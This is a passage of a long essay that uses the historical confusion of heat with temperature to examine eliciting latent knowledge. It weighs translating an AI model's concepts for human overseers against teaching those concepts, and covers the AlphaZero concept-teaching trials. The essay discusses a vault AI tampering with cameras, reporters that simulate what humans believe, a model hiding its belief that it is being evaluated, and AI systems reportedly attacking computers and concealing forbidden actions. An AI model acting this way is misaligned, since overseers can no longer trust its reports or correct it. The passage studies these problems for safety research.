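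The ice experiment suggests how she could reply. The case-by-case version says that little heat entered the ice, which is different from saying that the ice's temperature did not rise. The Experimenters did not make this distinction, so the version does not express the same proposition, and its disjointedness is a sign of that. Khalidi points out that the gloss describes the old word instead of using a modern equivalent. A reader cannot replace "degree of heat" with "the strength with which a hot body acts" in every sentence and then reason as the Experimenters did without also learning what they took strength to do.

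This reply leaves Kuhn and Carey's claims open to refutation, as it should. Their claim about "degree of heat" would be false if someone wrote a definition in modern terms that could replace the phrase wherever it occurs and preserve the Experimenters' arguments.

### Short worms and baby worms

Khalidi's own objection is about children. Carey's colleague Barbara Dosher doubted Carey's claim that preschoolers' concept of a baby differs from that of adults, so she asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said they did, and that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and said that worms have short worms. He explained that babies are small and helpless and need bigger animals to look after them, whereas a small worm can do everything a big one can.

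Khalidi sees no need for a different concept here. The boy can have the ordinary concept of a baby and wrongly believe that worms don't have babies. When children say that the sun is alive, they may just mean that it is active, and adults have a word for that. Of Carey's main examples, Khalidi thinks only "dead" needs a new term, because children use it both for what has died and for what never lived. In his view, one new term among many familiar ones does not make two systems of concepts incommensurable. He adds that it is easier to see how a child gets from one stage to the next if most of her concepts stay the same.

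He may be right about "baby". When Dosher pressed her son, he said you could think of short worms as baby worms if you wanted to, but you might as well think of small rocks as baby rocks. This sounds like more than a mistake about worms, though a boy who had the adult concept and was convinced babies must be helpless might say the same.

He is less convincing about "alive". When preschoolers give Carey examples of things that are not alive, they name George Washington, their grandfathers, monsters, fairies and pictures, but not tables and chairs, which should be the obvious examples if "alive" means active. Carey's daughter would also have had no reason, on that meaning, to find it funny that people can see statues. In a 1940 study, Russell and Dennis asked children whether things were alive or dead, instead of alive or not alive as other researchers had, and the answers followed the same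 pattern. So "alive" and "dead" seem to need explaining together, and a single new word would not be enough.

Khalidi's approach could also be tried on heat. One could say that the Experimenters had the concept of temperature and some false beliefs about it, including the belief that temperature passes through water more easily than through ice. Readers would then need a gloss explaining what anyone could have meant by that. Or one could coin a new word for the Experimenters' concept. Khalidi would not call this incommensurability, and perhaps the label matters little when only a few terms are involved. With or without the label, the historian has to explain the new word before anyone can read the text.

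### Is learning itself a translation?

The psychologists Lance Rips and Susan Hespos object to Carey's account of bootstrapping. They argue that if a process leads from the old concepts to the new ones, then there is a function from one set to the other, and that such a function is a way of translating between them. A learner could then have expressed the new concepts all along.

Carey replies that the important questions are what the function is and whether it counts as a translation. To translate is to express what somebody said in one language in another language one already has, as "I am happy" expresses "Je suis heureux". In bootstrapping, the learner uses her old concepts to construct a new language, whose terms have no equivalent in the old one. Carey grants that the new concepts are not entirely new, since the learner builds them with what she already has.

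Carey is right that a function need not be a translation. A rule that pairs every English sentence with its number of letters is a function, but it doesn't translate anything. Learning also draws on more than the learner's old concepts. Carol Smith's students had a formula from their teacher, pictures of boxes with dots in them and a thought experiment about rice. Nobody could have predicted what the students would come to mean by "density" from their earlier beliefs about weight alone.

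However, her reply does not show that translation is impossible in any particular case. She says it is impossible wherever learners need this kind of bootstrapping, but we can't know that they need it unless we already know that their old concepts could not express the new ones. The evidence for that has to come from studies of the learners. Rips and Hespos would have a much stronger case if they could write down the function for weight and density and show that each step combines only concepts that a six-year-old has.

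### A substitute phrase, a gloss and mastery

A person who meets an unfamiliar concept can find a phrase to substitute for it, get a brief explanation of it, or master it. Each is useful for different things.

A reader can answer some questions with a substitute phrase. If she reads "degree of cold" as temperature, for example, she will correctly learn that the Experimenters found sal ammoniac makes ice colder than nitre does. The substitution works as long as her question doesn't depend on the difference between the old concept and the new one, but nothing in the phrase shows her when it fails. If she goes on to the ice experiment with "temperature" in mind, she will probably conclude that the Experimenters were talking nonsense.

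A gloss lets her follow an explanation. She can see why the Experimenters took a steady thermometer to mean that the ice was keeping heat out, and why this was sensible given what they thought. She can also tell that a modern objection about latent heat would have meant nothing to them. But she is following someone else's reasoning, and may be lost when she meets a case the gloss doesn't cover.

Kuhn noticed this gap in physics students, who regularly said they had read a chapter and understood it perfectly, but could not solve the problems at the end. His explanation, which Bird (2012) quotes in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, is that the student has to find a way to see the new problem as like one she has already met. Bird compares this to an art expert recognising a painter's work after long study of other paintings. He also cites a 1981 study by Chi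 and colleagues, in which experts grouped physics problems by the principle needed to solve them, while beginners grouped them by the kinds of object involved.

Mastering a concept therefore takes varied examples and practice, and it happens gradually. Kuhn remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass, which helped him give up the idea that a moving object needs a force to keep it going. He had presumably also heard Newton's first law, but he would not have learned from the law alone which everyday motions to see differently.

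Someone who has mastered a concept can ask new questions with it, as the Experimenters did when they wondered whether used ice had grown weaker. A modern reader who has learned their concept should be able to think of similar questions and of trials to answer them. Black's students could follow his lectures without being able to ask, as he did, whether equal degrees stand for equal amounts of heat. He would not have reached that question through a substitute phrase.

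A learner can't easily tell whether she has learned a concept or only translated it. Kuhn's students were sincere when they said they had understood the chapter. To find out whether a gloss has taught a reader the concept, one has to give her a problem the gloss did not mention, or see what she asks next.

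## Should people be taught an AI model's concepts or given a translation?

People who oversee an AI model may end up in the position of a member of the Florentine academy questioning Joseph Black. If the model represents the world in categories they lack, they can ask for answers in words they already have or try to learn the model's concepts first. AI safety researchers have argued for both approaches to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report truthfully what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

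### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explain the problem with a story about an AI system that controls the sensors and machinery of a vault holding a diamond. Its main part is a predictor, which takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos would look just as good. But the predictor could hardly predict those videos correctly unless its internal state reflected the tampering.

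Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a trained component that answers people's questions from the predictor's internal state. Someone could ask whether the diamond is still in the room and reject any plan for which the answer is no. The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. One, the direct translator, finds the answer in what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video, so its answers differ from the direct translator's only when the video would fool people.

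Christiano and colleagues illustrate translation by imagining that the person and the predictor each have a network of connected variables. The person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor may instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. This is a small example of ontology mismatch, where a model represents the world in categories that do not match human ones. Translation is easy in this case, because the reporter can search the points for the diamond and then check which of the person's places contains it.

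ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and the human's. The mismatch could be much worse than the one about the diamond's location. For example, an AI might predict events from principles of sociology that don't involve any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's reasoning don't correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept.

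### An overseer who has only degrees of heat

Heat and temperature are a harder case than the diamond, but still simple enough to work through. Suppose the overseer reasons like the Experimenters and has a single concept, degree of heat, while the model separates quantity of heat from temperature. She asks which is hotter, the iron nail at 500 °C or the tub of water at 40 °C.

A reporter that answers by temperature will name the nail. This is useful if she wants to light some sulphur, but it will mislead her if she is deciding which of the two to keep out of her ice-house, because the nail can melt only about 7 grams of ice while the tub can melt about 5 kilograms. A reporter that answers by quantity of heat will name the tub, and she may then leave the nail beside the sulphur. Both answers are correct in the model's terms, but she goes wrong when she uses an answer about one quantity to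 draw a conclusion that holds only for the other.

A more complicated formula would not help. Christiano and colleagues expect each of the overseer's variables to correspond to some function of the predictor's variables. But the overseer believes that two bodies with the same thermometer reading have the same degree of heat, and that bodies with the same degree of heat melt the same amount of ice. A cup and a tub of water at 40 °C give the same reading, yet the tub melts far more ice. Any degrees of heat the reporter assigns to the cup and the tub will therefore contradict at least one of her beliefs.

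A third reporter could say what the overseer would believe. It would name the nail if she had been looking at a thermometer and the tub if she had been watching ice melt, so she would always agree with it and learn nothing. It would also fail on simple questions that don't involve the distinction she lacks. Iron at 500 °C does not visibly glow, so if the thermometer beside the nail were stuck at 20 degrees, she would think the nail was cold, and this reporter would wrongly tell her that it could not light the sulphur.

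Training on easy cases would not distinguish between these three reporters. With two equal cups of water and working thermometers, for example, the cup at the higher temperature also contains more heat, and the overseer can see which it is, so all three reporters give the right answer. Adding bodies of different sizes could make things worse, because the overseer would label some by temperature and others by quantity of heat, and only a reporter that simulated her would reproduce the mixture. Christiano and colleagues note that any mistake in the human labels favours the human simulator. An overseer with an undifferentiated concept of heat and temperature would make such mistakes very often.

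The last possibility is a reporter that teaches the overseer that "hotter" can mean either how strongly a body heats what it touches or how much heat it can give out in total. The nail is hotter in the first sense and the tub in the second. Of the four answers, only this one would help her with both the sulphur and the ice. But it takes longer to give and to understand, and nothing in the training described so far would produce it. An overseer who thinks her question has a single answer might well give it a low score for being evasive.

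### The case for translation

The overseer could avoid the difficulty by asking whether the sulphur will catch fire and how much ice will be left by evening, instead of which body is hotter. Those are the things she needs to know, and she and the model have the same concepts of sulphur, fire and ice. Only a small group of terms can't be translated, so a reporter can answer both questions without teaching her a new concept.

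The ELK report relies on something like this. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to a "narrow" version of the problem, which covers only straightforward questions about the world. They count an answer as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong, the model understands the question and the model knows the answer is wrong. They set aside borderline cases, which would probably include the question about the nail and the tub. A person who learns that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. The report argues that answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI. In a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano makes the related claim that eliciting knowledge only in the most straightforward cases would go much of the way towards safe deployment.

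Narrow questions can catch dangers that the person asking does not understand. The overseer would expect steam at 100 °C to be no more harmful than water at 100 °C, because a thermometer reads the same in both. But a gram of steam that condenses on skin and cools to body temperature releases nearly ten times as much heat as a gram of boiling water. She doesn't need to know this if she asks whether a plan will injure anyone. However, if she can only ask about outcomes, she has to think of the right ones. She can reject a bad plan, but she can't easily see what is wrong with it or suggest a better one.

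Working translation tools also exist. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that turns a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state, into ordinary text. It uses two modules, which both start as copies of the model. The first describes an activation in writing, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not write this in its output.

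People can misread an explanation that scores well on the rebuilding test. Suppose the first module writes "very hot" for an activation that represents a high temperature. The second module, a copy of the same model, decodes "hot" as temperature and rebuilds the activation perfectly. The overseer, who thinks in degrees of heat, reads the same words and expects a lot of ice to melt. The good score shows only that the text carries information to another copy of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or easy to interpret. They therefore corroborated their findings from the Opus examination with independent methods, which is better evidence than the rebuilding score alone.

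Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has since moved further in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has found it feasible to turn internal activity into text, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, when its team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate problems.

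Lindsey's reasons for urgency favour translation. People have monitored models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor has to flag a problem while the model is acting, and teaching an overseer a new concept could take too long. Eighth-graders, for example, needed a ten-week unit to make progress with density.

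### The case for teaching

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Even when a model seems to share a human concept, they expect close inspection to reveal differences. They propose inventing words for human concepts that a model should learn and for a model's concepts that people should learn.

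One of their reasons is that a familiar label hides these differences. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own label, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't found yet. The Experimenters could have made the same mistake with a model of heat. If they had found a unit whose activity rose with temperature, they would probably have called it the degree-of-heat unit, and any test using equal weights of one substance would have confirmed the name.

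Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image model made sense, but with ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100% of them are easy to interpret. If this holds widely, the messy mismatches that Christiano and colleagues fear may be rarer than they thought. A mismatch like the one over heat would still be possible, because an observer can find a neuron easy to interpret and still apply the wrong concept to it.

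Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but object that such descriptions are cumbersome. Someone who had to describe a house every time she mentioned one could not easily go on to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This claim is more modest than Kuhn's, which is that the old term has no equivalent phrase at all. But convenience matters a great deal when people reason with a concept. Carnot could hardly have worked out his comparison with a water mill if he had needed a paragraph for each of the two quantities.

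Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a new word doesn't bring understanding with it. It lets people refer to a concept they don't yet understand, which makes it a placeholder in Carey's sense. They also say that new words don't settle whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They judge a word by whether people can do something useful with it.

Some people expect the gap to close by itself as larger models learn more from human writing. Hewitt and colleagues reply that it will widen, because a machine that outperforms people must be doing something people don't yet know how to do. This doesn't quite follow, since a machine could outperform people through speed and memory while using concepts they already have, as a pocket calculator does. Superhuman results make new concepts more likely, but researchers have to examine a particular model to find out whether it has any.

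People still have to be taught what a word means. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models do this teaching through conversations in which the model keeps track of what the person knows and where she is confused. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internals. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. A good teacher would notice that the overseer expects the hotter of two bodies always to melt more ice, and would choose the nail and the tub as the next example.

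This proposal is attractive because a conversation, unlike a fixed text, can reveal which concept the learner has. Wiser's work on the word "heat" suggests how much this matters, since students who take "heat" to mean hotness misunderstand a correct lesson. But a model that uses a concept may be unable to explain it. Kim and colleagues compare this to native speakers, who speak fluently without being able to state the rules of their grammar. They suggest that the person and the model could work out the concept together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and the model answering them.

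Kim and colleagues also assume a cooperative model. They say that teaching by conversation may not suit a model that deceives people, and that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work. In June 2025 they thought people had a window to catch up while models remained largely cooperative. By December 2026 Lindsey was describing how Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents make it less safe to rely on a lesson that nobody has checked, though they don't show that a model would mislead someone about a concept.

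### Whether people could learn fast enough

The ELK report considers teaching people new facts as a way to train honest reporters. It starts with a proposal to have a human operator tamper with the vault and label the results, since she knows what she did even when observers can't tell. A reporter trained on these labels could still learn to reason only in human terms, but more thoroughly than any observer. It would get the operator's cases right but miss an attack that exploited a fact about transistors unknown to people. So Christiano and colleagues ask whether AI assistants could help people learn such facts. The operator could then use them to plan attacks and label the results correctly, and a reporter that relied on the old human understanding would get these cases wrong.

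In the heat example, assistants would teach the overseer the distinction between heat and temperature before she labelled any training data. She would then label the nail and the tub consistently, and the reporter that simulated her old, muddled judgments would lose its advantage. This works only if she learns every concept that the model could use against her.

Christiano and colleagues object that people may not be able to keep up with what a model learns. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts a model's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors, while people learn by observing, arguing and experimenting. Either process might acquire a particular piece of knowledge more easily than the other. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than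 a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the model without it, because otherwise developers would have a strong reason to skip it. An assistant able to teach people everything the model has learned might need far more.

The history of heat both supports and weakens this objection. Scientists took about a century to distinguish heat from temperature, while pupils in Baser's trial made good progress in four weeks. But the pupils had a teacher who could explain the distinction as well as use it, and Christiano and colleagues argue that producing such a teacher may be the part that takes the most resources.

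They also consider searching directly for the change in people's understanding that would most improve their predictions, and having people adopt it. In the worst case, the best predictive model might contain none of the concepts people care about. Someone who could follow every molecule in a tub and its thermometer could predict each reading without using the concept of hot water. If she couldn't connect the molecules with her old ideas, she couldn't tell whether a high reading meant the water was hot or the thermometer was faulty.

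Physicists identified temperature with the average energy of the molecules' motion, a connection that is easy to check once someone has suggested it. Christiano and colleagues think something similar could happen with an AI model. They imagine aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our world. Writing that code ourselves might take tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years. They aren't satisfied with this, because they cannot say how people would recognise the right correspondence in every case.

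They deliberately set a severe standard, rejecting a method as soon as they can think of a plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. So the objection shows that teaching might fail for some possible model, but not how often people would fail to keep up with real ones. A method that taught overseers half of what they were missing would still leave them better off than they are now.

### Checking a teacher who might mislead

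A pupil learning about heat can check what her teacher tells her. If he says that a mixture of ice and boiling water will end up much colder than she expects, she can make the mixture and read a thermometer. She already understands the reading, the teacher cannot alter it, and little is lost if he is wrong. The vault's overseer has a harder task, because the model she wants to check operates the building and may have tampered with the camera she would use to check it. She needs at least some instruments that the model cannot reach.

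The overseer also cannot check a lesson by asking whether each step sounds right. Several proposals for training trustworthy AI assistants, including debate and iterated amplification, depend on breaking a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. The ELK report assumes for the sake of argument that these proposals succeed. Conceptual change poses a particular problem for them. An honest lesson on heat includes the statement that melting ice takes in heat without getting hotter, which the overseer would mark wrong because to her it is a contradiction. She might give a better mark to a teacher who said that the ice was keeping the heat out, which is roughly what the Experimenters believed. She would do better to judge the lesson by its predictions, because she can compare the predicted temperature of a mixture with the measured one before she understands the reason for the result.

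A lesson can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the model teaches her Q = mcΔT and never mentions latent heat. Every mixture of warm and cold water she tries will come out as the lesson predicts. She will still be wrong about ice and boiling water, and she could miss a problem in a plan that depends on melting. Someone other than the teacher therefore has to choose the test cases, and some should lie outside the lesson. Choosing those is hard because she doesn't know what is missing. Simple, varied experiments with familiar materials would probably lead her to ice fairly soon. A gap in a lesson about computer security or biology could be much harder to find by experiment.

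Even a true and complete lesson about heat might not describe how the model reasons. A mixing jar can show that quantity of heat is a useful concept, but the model may be planning with a different one. To check, researchers need access to the model's internal state. Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers change parts of the model while it explains what it is doing, much as surgeons talk with a patient during brain surgery. If the model has a variable for quantity of heat, researchers could raise it while holding the variable for temperature fixed. The model should then predict that more ice will melt but that the thermometer reading will stay the same. If the predicted reading rises, either the researchers have found the wrong variable or the model's explanation is wrong.

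Kim and colleagues argue that it would be hard for a deceptive model to keep its explanations consistent with such evidence, but they offer this as a hypothetical example and don't test it. The ELK report considers a related check, comparing a reporter's answers across many similar situations and penalising inconsistencies. People might then notice if a reporter reports tampering only when it is obvious. But Christiano and colleagues also warn that training might produce a reporter that gives consistent false answers. Interventions on the model's internals seem more promising than questions alone, because they don't depend on how the model words its answers.

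Pupils' sense that they have understood something is a poor check on whether they have. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns that AI tools can leave scientists believing they understand more about the world than they do. Kuhn's physics students felt sure they had understood a chapter but could not solve its problems, even though nobody had tried to mislead them. A model that adapts its explanations to each person could make this worse, because people usually stop asking questions once a lesson seems clear.

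Kim and colleagues propose a better test, in which the pupil predicts how the model will apply its concept to new examples and the researchers compare her predictions with the model's judgments. They could give the overseer ten pairs of bodies in which the hotter one contains less heat, and ask her which body in each pair the model will rank higher for quantity of heat. She will get all ten wrong if she is still judging by temperature, and if she is guessing, she has about one chance in a thousand of getting all ten right. Pairs of equal cups of water would be useless, because she could get them right with her old concept.

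People may have no safe way to test some of the most important concepts as Black tested his thermometer, by mixing hot and cold water. They can test an explanation on small plans that do little harm if they go wrong, but a large plan may depend on something the small ones never involve. Black's test had the same limit, because it could not show whether equal degrees stood for equal amounts of heat at the temperature of a furnace.

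## Experiments in teaching people what a model has learned

Chess is a good subject for experiments in teaching people a model's concepts, because programs play it better than any human and a wrong lesson does little harm. Google DeepMind trained the chess program AlphaZero by having it play against itself, without showing it any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that human players seemed to lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

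A grandmaster could learn a little or a lot from such a lesson, just as a pupil can from a lesson on heat. She might only solve more puzzles than before. She might solve puzzles that were not in the lesson, which is harder to do from memory. Or she might understand the concept as Black understood quantity of heat, knowing when to use it, when to use a different concept, and how the two are related.

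### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that follows lines of play several moves ahead. For each position, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, with 16,384 entries in one of the layers Schut and colleagues used. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, called a concept vector. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept.

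The method assumes that the network stores concepts in a fairly simple way, so it will miss any stored differently. The assumption has some support, since McGrath and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, that many human chess concepts could be read from the trained network with reasonable accuracy.

McGrath and colleagues knew which concepts they were looking for and Schut and colleagues did not, so they had no labelled examples to work from. Instead they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with an inferior line from the same search. If AlphaZero preferred the first because of some concept, that concept should be stronger in it at each step:

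v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here v is the concept vector, and z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred line and the inferior one. Where AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something, the researchers reverse the inequality. Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so they choose the one whose entries have the smallest total, ignoring their signs, which tends to set most entries to zero. The conditions also have to exclude the all-zero vector, which would give every position the same score. The problem is convex, so standard methods can reliably find the best solution.

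Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and after one move they were (0.6, 0.2, 0.9) in the preferred line and (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) in the inferior one. The vector (0, 0, 1) qualifies because it scores the preferred line higher, at 0.9 against 0.3. The vector (0, −1, 0) also qualifies, with scores of −0.2 and −0.5. Because one comparison isn't enough to choose between them, Schut and colleagues used every step of the line and added inferior lines that branched off one or more moves later.

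### Choosing what to teach

Most of the vectors this method produces are useless for teaching because they represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. To look for ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers started from positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

The researchers then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to another network. They ran AlphaZero's search on many positions and kept those where the concept vector scored the preferred line at least as high as an inferior one at every step. They call these positions prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished program's choices on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. It learned more from prototypes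 than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and measured how many independent directions the activations from each covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

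Neither filter shows that people lack a concept or could learn it. The novelty filter finds patterns that fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit human games, but a grandmaster might understand such an idea and avoid it because it is hard to play under time pressure. The student network was an earlier version of its teacher, so it already represented chess in much the same way. Only a trial with people could show whether lacking that shared representation affects what human players can learn.

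### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

All four grandmasters had held or still held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and in the third, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, counting repeats. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and third phases, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

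| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The article prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6% beside it fits 7 of 16.)

Everyone improved, and the group's total rose from 13 correct answers to 24. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

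Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation and the changes were as even as the reported counts allow (five concepts gaining two puzzles, three gaining one, three unchanged and two losing one), the standard error would be about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, so the improvement may well be real, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure implies. Almost half the gain also came from the first grandmaster. The other three together went from 13 to 19 out of 40, which could easily be luck.

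*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the first version of the study, called the work "an important first milestone". The 2025 version advises readers to treat the result only as a proof of concept, which is fairer.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster played the natural move, bringing a bishop to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first sends the bishop further forward to attack a knight. Black drives it away with a pawn, and it retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws Black's pawn forward, which leaves the king less safe. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and goes on developing its pieces. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if Black's pawn had not moved.

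Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn from in front of White's own king, something players normally avoid. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that their descriptions may not capture it, and that it isn't obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common. To understand the concept better, they also looked for links between its vector and concepts that people had already labelled, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces.

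The trial had no control group of players, although the researchers did have a control for the student network, which they also trained on random positions. They could similarly have given some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the players learned only that AlphaZero's answer is usually strange and that they should distrust the first move that comes to mind, which would help with all 13 concepts without teaching any of them. Schut and colleagues consider this possibility and think such strong players would be less susceptible to it because they look for unusual ideas anyway. But when the student network trained on the prototypes for one concept, it also improved on random positions, so the prototypes evidently taught it something general as well.

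The test was easier because every puzzle in the third phase called for one of the concepts. A chess test comparable to the nail and the tub would mix AlphaZero's puzzles with similar-looking ones where the ordinary move is best. In one of the published positions, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue the attack, while AlphaZero brings its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. A player who understood why would know what change to the position would make the attack correct, while someone who had only learned to prefer strange moves would get the altered version wrong.

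The players also didn't have to state the concepts. They never saw a label, and the method does not produce a written description. They did write about their thinking on each puzzle, and one explained clearly that the quiet queen move stopped a knight from advancing, protected a pawn and prepared the push in front of the king. That explains one move, but doesn't connect it with the queen sacrifice in the other puzzle. Even if a player had made the connection, the researchers would have had little to check it against, because nobody has a correct account of this chess concept in words, as physics teachers do for latent heat.

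Kuhn would not have considered this a fatal flaw, since he thought that people learn much of their science from examples rather than definitions. Schut and colleagues chose examples partly to avoid needing a new language between people and the machine. But if the players can't be asked to explain the concept, the new puzzles are the only evidence that they learned it, and four per concept is very few. The trial also ended with the third phase, so it did not test whether the players still had the ideas months later or ever used them in a game.

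The chess study is therefore modest evidence that experts can apply some of a model's ideas to new positions, but it isn't evidence of conceptual change. Grandmasters already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, and Schut and colleagues say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines such ideas and where it uses them. A player can learn this without changing any of her chess concepts, just as a two-year-old can learn the breeds of dog without changing her concept of a dog.

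### Go players after AlphaGo

People had been learning from game-playing programs for years without anyone extracting concept vectors. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat a world champion, Lee Sedol, at the board game Go. One of its moves, the 37th of the second game, surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examines how professional Go changed after AlphaGo appeared. The study used a superhuman Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of their moves improved significantly after AlphaGo. According to the paper, the machines' innovations spread to human players and led them to further new ideas of their own.

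With this much data, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compares periods rather than groups of players, so anything else that changed after 2016 could have contributed. A professional who had only memorised the opening moves that the grading program rates highest would also score well. This takes skill, but it requires no more understanding than putting numbers into a formula.

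The human innovations are more interesting than the average improvement because players could not have copied moves that no machine had yet shown. If they found good moves by building on what machines had played, they were applying what they had learned to new cases. But records of moves can't show what the players were thinking. A professional might have changed her idea of what makes a position strong, or she might have noticed that a move once thought bad was playable and tried a few variations on it. To find out which happened, researchers would have to ask players to judge unfamiliar positions and explain their judgments.

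Chess players learned from AlphaZero in much the same way, by studying its games and picking out recurring themes, some of which the book *Game Changer* analysed in detail. Schut and colleagues object that people who do this see the program through ideas they already have. The worry is reasonable, but the grandmasters in their own trial also had to use their existing ideas to make sense of AlphaZero's moves.

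### A new word for a language model

The chess players and Go players were not given a word for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had argued that people and models need new words for each other's concepts. In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to make such words by adding invented ones to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google.

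A language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues initially gave each invented word the embedding of an unrelated existing word. They added an instruction to ordinary questions, asking for the kind of answer the new word named, and paired each question with an answer that had the quality they wanted, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, to make such answers more likely and the model's usual kind of answer less likely. Each word had 2,100 training examples.

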